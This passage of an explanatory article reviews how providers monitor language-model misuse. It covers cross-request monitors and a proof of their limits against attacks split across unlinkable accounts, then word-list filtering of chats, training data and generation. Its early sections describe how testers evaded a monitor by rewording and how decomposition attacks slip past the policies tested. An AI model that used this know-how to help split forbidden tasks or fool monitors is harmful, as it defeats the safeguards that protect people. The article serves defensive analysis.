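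Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that describing related work in different vocabulary could put it in different clusters, so even this system depended partly on wording. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several nearby clusters instead of one. They were surprised to find that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse similar jailbreaks across accounts.

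Clustering by similarity can miss requests that serve the same purpose but differ in subject. A question about a film's main characters and one about the guests at a funeral have little in common unless the reader knows the purpose. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by training an embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful goal. A second embedding model, left unchanged, keeps the system from treating people as accomplices just because they asked about related things.

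TwinGate uses no account information. The researchers trained and tested it on 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks, and kept the test tasks out of the training data. It detected more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. But the harmless requests were ordinary questions and pieces of harmless tasks, so the test doesn't show what happens when an ordinary user makes the same request as an attacker.

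### When nothing connects the requests

Four months later, a team with the same lead researcher examined that case and proved a limit that applies to every monitor, however good its language model (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*).

Suppose three new accounts each send one request, and the three answers together would complete a forbidden task. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers or to three strangers who will never meet. The provider receives the same text at the same times from the same accounts in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart. A better embedding or a second reading of the answers doesn't help, because it would still be analyzing identical records. The cases differ in who ends up with the answers, which is decided outside the service.

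The researchers then worked out how many benign requests must be blocked to stop an attacker whose request for each piece is hidden among matched benign requests. Suppose there are two forbidden tasks with two pieces each. Ordinary users send 10 requests for one piece of the first task and 30 for the other, and 20 and 25 for the pieces of the second. (The counts are invented.) Withholding one piece is enough to stop a task, so blocking everyone who asks for the pieces with 10 and 20 benign requests stops both tasks. This plan blocks 30 benign requests, the fewest possible.

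If the provider will accept only 3 blocked harmless requests on average, the monitor can do no better than to carry out the full plan one time in ten, at random, and block nothing otherwise. Each attack then succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor can't tell the requests apart, so stopping the first task with probability *r* means blocking at least 10*r* harmless requests on average, and stopping the second with the same probability means blocking at least 20*r*. The total, 30*r*, can't exceed 3, so *r* can't exceed 10%.

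In general, let *D* be the number of benign requests that the monitor must block to stop every task, and *B* the expected number that it does block. For a *B* no larger than *D*, the lowest possible success rate for an attacker who makes one attempt is

> success rate = 1 − B/D.

This is the rate for the task most likely to succeed. Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse when asked directly. The tasks have 365 pieces in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 matched benign requests, at least 10 for each piece. For each task, they counted the requests matched to the piece with the fewest. Those counts add up to *D* = 1,998, or 17.5% of the benign requests.

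| Matched benign requests blocked | *B* | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57 | 97.1% |
| 1% | 114 | 94.3% |
| 5% | 570 | 71.5% |
| 10% | 1,139 | 43.0% |
| 17.5% | 1,998 | 0% |

A provider that blocks only 1% of these requests can therefore expect at least one kind of attack to succeed about 94% of the time. It could do somewhat better on average by focusing on the tasks with the rarest pieces. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean blocking 2.2% of the benign requests.

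The 17.5% is a share of matched requests only. If these made up 1% of a service's traffic, the monitor would block less than 0.2% of all requests. But the blocks would affect only people who needed one of the 91 blocked pieces, and they would be refused every time.

### What the proof assumes

The formula holds only if the attacker makes one attempt at each piece and has no other way to complete the task. Each request must belong to only one task, and the monitor must know which piece of each task it can block with the least disruption. Most importantly, the provider must be unable to observe anything that makes the attacker's request more likely to be harmful than the benign ones.

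Some of these conditions may overstate the defender's difficulty. For example, blocking a piece that several tasks share stops all of them at once. When the researchers merged 80% of the pieces in this way, full protection required blocking 13.4% of the benign requests, down from 17.5%. Other conditions favor the defender. The proof assumes that the monitor has unlimited computing power, a complete history and perfect knowledge of what each request is for.

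The condition about the attacker's request is the most open to dispute. Real attackers may pay with the same card, work at unusual hours or ask questions in a recognisable order. In the espionage campaign described in the previous section, Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, as Brown and colleagues point out. The proof applies only when attackers leave no such traces.

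A monitor can stop attacks while blocking few benign requests if ordinary users come in groups that the provider recognises. Suppose all the benign requests for a piece come from one company's account, and the attacker uses a new account. The monitor can block the first request from each unfamiliar account and allow the rest, so the company loses one request. With one piece chosen for each of the 91 tasks, this rule blocks 91 of the 11,393 benign requests, or 0.8%, and stops every attack.

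Real users would fall somewhere between these extremes. When the researchers assigned benign requests to groups at random, attacks had a median success rate of 80% against a rule of this kind with a 1% cap. The rate ranged from 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. Attacks succeed more often when they can be repeated, and with a 1% cap even the most favourable grouping lets 37% succeed by the second attempt.

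### Ten policies tested

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on their data. They required each policy to block no more than 1% of the matched benign requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated ones, which came mostly from real conversations with chatbots. One policy applied no defence. Another had the unrealistic advantage of information about exactly which piece each request was for.

The table shows results for one attempt. Its success rates are averages over groups of similar tasks, so they can be lower than the limit for the hardest task to stop.

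| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Neutral records of each request, judged together | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary, judged with the new request | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Classifier based on words and letters | 94.6% | 1.32% |
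| Judge that also reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Matching each request to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% |

Of the ten policies, the running summary stopped the most attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped fewer than 3%. On 11 other groups of tasks that the policies had not been adjusted for, the same monitor stopped 97.5% of attacks, but only by blocking 64.7% of the matched benign requests. Every policy that met the caps on those tasks let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

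Five of the eight realistic scoring methods could distinguish a request for one of the pieces from an unrelated request at least 96.9% of the time, so poor understanding was not the main cause of the failure. They couldn't tell an attacker's request for a piece from anyone else's. Across the thresholds the researchers tried on the 11 further groups, the typical policy was only 1.03 times as likely to block the attacker's request as a matched benign one.

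The policy with exact knowledge shows why grouping requests matters more than reading them. It kept a single record of the pieces everyone had received and blocked any request that would complete a task. This stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of the benign requests. When the policy kept a separate record for each account and the attacker used new accounts, it blocked no benign requests, but every attack succeeded. If it could have grouped requests by who would combine the answers, it would have stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

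These results don't invalidate the better ones for clustering and TwinGate. The researchers had to adapt both systems, and their version of clustering used a small 2-billion-parameter model as the judge. Their first version of TwinGate read only the beginning of each request, but a repaired version still blocked nothing within the caps. The larger difference is in the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed hacking exercises with general programming and web use, which a monitor can partly tell apart by subject. Sun and colleagues made the harmless requests match the attack, and rotated which request counted as the attacker's so that the text could not reveal it.

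Which test is closer to real use depends on how often ordinary people ask for the same things as attackers. Nobody has published data that would settle this, since public collections of chatbot conversations don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. The overlap is probably large for common programming work, but it may be small for unusual questions about dangerous biology, in which case a monitor might do much better on them than the table suggests.

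### Adding the missing information

A provider can get around this limit by learning more about who is asking or by controlling what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several ways to do this and note that each one reduces access or can be evaded.

Verifying identity is the most direct way to group one person's requests. If everyone had to show a passport or company registration to open an account, a monitor could usually judge each person's requests together. Several people could still work together under their own names. Verification would also attach a name to every question about an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Some people would stop asking, and those without the right documents could not use the service. A database of names and questions would also attract thieves and governments.

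A provider could in principle learn less about its users by relying on a *privacy-preserving credential*, a cryptographic proof of some fact about a person that doesn't reveal who the person is. The credential could show that someone has only one account without giving the provider a name. But the monitor would still store that account's questions, which may themselves identify the person.

Making new accounts harder to get or use affects privacy less. The provider could charge a fee, impose a waiting period or limit what new accounts can do. But a fee that deters attackers may exclude ordinary users first. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' data have four pieces on average, so at $20 per account, an attacker would pay $80 to use a new account for each piece. A state-backed group could easily afford that, but some students could not afford even one account.

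Providers can also reserve their most dangerous models for approved customers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and helps fix security flaws. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers would get it at first, because of concerns about misuse. Organisations can apply through a trusted-access form.

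Approval could have helped Hugging Face's security team, whose requests looked exactly like an intruder's. But somebody has to decide who deserves approval. A large security company can presumably prove what it does more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, although both may need to defend against the same attack. An approved customer can also have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

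A provider can approve specific uses of a model instead of granting full access. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. For instance, a customer might be allowed to test only its own servers. A provider that checks who owns a server no longer has to guess a request's purpose from its wording.

Controlling how people use the answers works even when the provider doesn't know who they are. In the payroll example, the company could let planners build a budget inside the database and show them only the finished budget, so they never have two totals to subtract. Similarly, a provider could run a program for the user in a closed environment instead of handing over the code. This is much less useful to someone who needs the code, and it does nothing about answers a person can read and remember.

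The agents in DecompBench work inside the company's own systems, so the company can also monitor the changes they make there, whichever account asked for them.

All monitoring across requests also has a downside for people who have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A provider that uses clustering compares each customer's requests with those of strangers, and may refuse one person partly because of what the others asked. That person would find it hard to appeal, since the provider could not explain the refusal without revealing other people's requests.

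## What word lists are still good for

Word lists work well when a piece of text does harm wherever it appears. A company can use one to keep a leaked password out of its chat service, because any message containing the password exposes it, whether the sender is a thief or an employee warning a colleague. Word lists can also pick out texts for a slower filter or a person to read. They do much worse when context matters and a match alone decides what happens.

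### When the string itself is the problem

If the operator's rule is that no message may contain a certain string, a blocklist applies exactly that rule. Errors can come only from the matching, such as when it misses a disguised spelling or flags the string inside a longer word. A long random password is an easy case because it almost never appears in ordinary text. But the blocklist then contains the password, so the operator has to restrict who can read the list and keep the matched entry out of error messages.

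A platform can ban a slur outright, even in quotations. A filter that blocks a teacher for quoting the slur is then applying the rule correctly, although the teacher may reasonably object to the rule. If the platform lets people quote or reclaim the word, its rule depends on meaning, and a word list can only flag messages for a person to review.

Muted words are different because the person who chooses the word is also the one who misses harmless posts. Someone who hasn't seen a film can mute its title for a week, lose a few posts about the soundtrack, and unmute it afterwards, without changing anyone else's feed. The mute won't hide a post that says "the captain dies" without naming the film.

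### Speed, cost and inspection

Pattern-matching checks took less than a millisecond in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026). Trained safety classifiers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took about 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds per input in *RealGuard* (2026). *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of keeping 90% of calls to its guard model under 100 milliseconds, not counting network delays. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, and notes that a filter on the answer can't finish until the main model has.

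These measurements come from different machines, so the comparison is rough. A user waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice another 68 milliseconds. The difference matters more to someone checking hundreds of millions of documents.

Filters also differ in cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares guard models with classifiers that rely on word frequencies and run on ordinary processors. The two guard models cost 45 and 80 times as much per request as one of these classifiers. A plain blocklist should be cheaper still because it does less arithmetic.

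An operator can also predict what a change to the list will do. Removing an entry unblocks only the texts that matched no other entry, while retraining a guard model can change its verdict on any text. *RealGuard* gives a way to decode the model's internal reasoning for inspection, but decoding adds 218 to 245 milliseconds, and deleting a line from the decoded reasoning does not correct the model.

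### Lists that select texts for closer reading

In a two-stage filter, the list scans everything and passes only the matches to a guard model or a person. Suppose the film club adds "dies" to its list but has moderators read the matches before any are removed. The longer list finds 30 of the 50 giveaways, along with 70 harmless messages. The moderators read 100 messages instead of 1,000, and if they judge them all correctly, no harmless message is removed.

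But recall is still 60%. The other 20 giveaways contain no listed word, so they never reach a moderator. If *r₁* is the share of harmful texts that the list passes on, and *r₂* is the share of those that the reviewer recognises, then

> recall of the whole filter = r₁ × r₂.

A better reviewer can raise *r₂* to 100%, but the total can never exceed *r₁*. The cost depends on the share of all texts that the list passes on, *s*:

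> average cost per text = cost of the list + s × cost of the review.

An operator can therefore afford a broad list with many false positives, as long as the reviewers can keep up.

Majhi and colleagues found a serious version of the recall problem in a three-stage filter that used patterns, then a word-frequency classifier, then a small neural model. When attacks came from the same sources as its training data, the classifier decided 80% of the prompts itself with almost no loss of accuracy. When attacks came from five other sources, it rated 72% of them harmless with high confidence, so the neural model never received them. The classifier gave almost no weight to words missing from its training data.

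### Filtering what a model learns

*Deep Ignorance* applied a term list to a language model's training documents. The researchers wanted to remove specialist biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used less dangerous knowledge of related subjects as a stand-in for it. They focused mainly on models that anyone can download, because a developer can't control the filters on someone else's computer.

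In one study, researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects they wanted to keep out of the training data, then check each term's relevance. They kept only terms that were common enough in those papers compared with general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of the resulting 6,178 terms went straight into the training data. In the two-stage version, a document with two or more went to a trained classifier, which approved or removed it.

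The list selected 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training stage, or about 34.5 million. The classifier could skip the rest, so even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers also trained models using the list as the only filter, removing every document it selected. The table compares the versions. Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions, and the general knowledge score is an average of four tests.

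| Main training stage | Final training stage | Unwanted biology, answer options hidden | Unwanted biology, options shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | no filter | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.0% |
| list alone | list alone | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| list alone | list and classifier | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| list and classifier | list and classifier | 25.7% | 35.3% | 57.4% |

All three filters removed about the same amount of unwanted knowledge. Adding the classifier may have preserved slightly more general knowledge, but the differences are small. In both of the paper's principal models, the word list alone determined what was removed from the main training data, so the result that made the paper well known depended less on two-stage filtering than its description suggests.

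Those models also still did poorly on the biology questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training on the unwanted subjects, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of this resistance comes from the missing documents. The filtering also didn't stop a model from using a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

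### Documents the term list missed

A document that explains an unwanted subject using fewer than two listed terms escapes this filter, however good the classifier is. On the researchers' test documents, the list had 98% recall, missing about 190 of 10,809.

That figure is probably too high. The researchers took 1,027 of those documents from web pages that the list had already selected, so the list could not miss any of them. The rest were scientific papers like those that supplied the list's terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. The instructions for turning a paper into a lecture required the model to keep all technical terminology. The test doesn't measure how often the list misses a web page written in ordinary language, and nobody measured this on the real training data.

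Still, the documents the filter missed don't seem to have mattered much. With the answer options hidden, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as guessing, so the missed documents had not taught them enough to answer. They scored higher with the options shown, which could reflect some remaining knowledge or clues in the options.

Word lists suit specialist biology better than threats because people usually write about specialist biology in specialist vocabulary, while a threat can consist entirely of common words. A filter on training data can also succeed while missing some documents, because a model needs many of them to learn a subject well, but a threat that a chat filter misses reaches the victim.

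False positives were a bigger problem. Of the test documents the list flagged, 44% were unwanted, but more than a third of all the test documents were unwanted, a much higher share than on the web. Another version used a stricter test for removal, so the list and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the main training documents. If that classifier was right, only about 11% of the real documents the list flagged were unwanted.

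The classifier in the table's two-stage versions removed documents more readily. For example, it rejected an article about oil prices and an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises this loss of data and argues that accurate labels are hard to get for so many documents.

### The C4 corpus

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of web pages from 2019 that developers used to train Google's T5 and other language models. Its creators deleted every page that contained any entry on a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

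In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the word list to find out what the list had removed. Their version had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in the original, so the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

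The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. These groups are too broad to give an exact error rate, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

They then used a program to estimate which variety of English each page was in:

| Variety of English | Pages the list removed |
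|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program had learned from tweets and census data, and may have associated swearing with particular groups, which would exaggerate the gap. But a gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from the program. African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents left in C4, so a model trained on C4 would have had little chance to learn that variety.

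The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these removals therefore met the standard of the list's creators, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build such collections.

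### Banning words while a model writes

A developer can also apply a blocklist while a language model writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The developer sets the probability of the banned words to zero and scales up the others so they still add up to 100%.

Suppose a model is completing "The mayor is full of" and gives a banned word a probability of 40% and "lies" 20%. Removing the banned word raises the probability of "lies" to 20/60, or 33%. The model may still insult the mayor, because the ban removes a word without changing what led the model towards an insult.

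Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested such a ban on GPT-2, an early language model, using the same public list as C4. They had GPT-2 continue the beginnings of about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

| Method | After a non-toxic beginning | After a toxic beginning |
|---|---|---|
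| None | 48% | 88% |
| Banned words | 43% | 81% |
| Higher probability for words typical of non-toxic text | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |

The ban lowered toxicity scores only a little, and the real improvement may have been smaller. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, which reacts strongly to swear words, so removing those words could lower a text's score without making it less hostile. Further training worked much better because it changed the model's tendencies, although almost a quarter of the non-toxic beginnings still led to at least one toxic continuation.

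GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models and had no training in how to respond to people, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. But a word ban works the same way on a newer model, which can express the same thing in many more ways.

### What developers use now

Developers still use word lists in data preparation. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) calls them a "common preprocessing step", though it also calls them brittle compared with a trained toxicity classifier. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a dataset whose developers scored web addresses by the words in them and also used a blocklist of 4.6 million sites.

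Trained classifiers now do much of the filtering that word lists used to do. *Apertus* (2025) trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This avoids a fixed list, but it removes the same share of documents in every language, regardless of how many are toxic. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, accepts texts with low toxicity scores, rejects those with high scores and can send the rest to a language model. Unlike a term list that sends every match for review, it limits this compute-heavy step to uncertain cases.

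A filter can also remove part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to identify individual tokens related to medicine, which they used as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Unlike a blocklist, the classifier uses the surrounding text. Their largest model learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. That model had only 1.8 billion parameters, but the effect grew with model size.

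Filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on some toxic text were easier to make less toxic afterwards, perhaps because they represented toxicity more distinctly. Developers therefore also train models to behave safely after their initial training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both automated data filtering and separate safety training.

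It is hard to know exactly how the largest companies filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about their filters. Some said only that they removed harmful content.

Classifiers don't necessarily treat groups more equally than word lists do. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the word list used for C4 on new web pages, and it removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. One trained classifier removed far fewer of both, 0.9% and 0.3%, but the women's rate was three times the men's. A developer would probably want some of those removals, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

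### Working rules for an operator

When context matters, a match should lead to a review rather than a deletion. Many medical and legal pages could have stayed in the C4 dataset if a classifier had checked the matches. The operator also has to limit the list to what reviewers can handle, because a moderator with thousands of alerts may start approving or rejecting them without reading them.

The operator should test both kinds of error by having people read some of the messages that the list let through as well as some that it flagged. Suppose a list flags 5,000 of one million messages. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged messages and find that 300 are harmful, so precision is about 60% and the list has found about 3,000 harmful messages. They also read 2,000 of the unflagged messages and find 10 harmful ones. At that rate, the list has missed about 4,975, and its recall is 3,000/7,975, or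 38%. (These counts are invented.)

With only 10 harmful messages in the second sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%. A larger sample would narrow this range, but when harm is rare, someone has to read many messages to find enough harmful ones. The operator can also test whether anything used after the list catches harmful texts without listed words, using a separate set of such texts paired with harmless ones on the same subjects. This set can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Someone has to collect the harmful texts without using the list, or the test will repeat the mistake with the 1,027 web pages in *Deep Ignorance*.

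The operator should also record who is wrongly blocked, by community, language or dialect, where it can do so without guessing individuals' identities. To do this, it must keep at least a sample of the blocked texts. Dodge and colleagues could examine what C4 had lost only because the original web pages were still available. If the records show that one entry mostly blocks harmless messages from one group, the operator can remove that entry or send its matches to a person, without changing the rest of the list.
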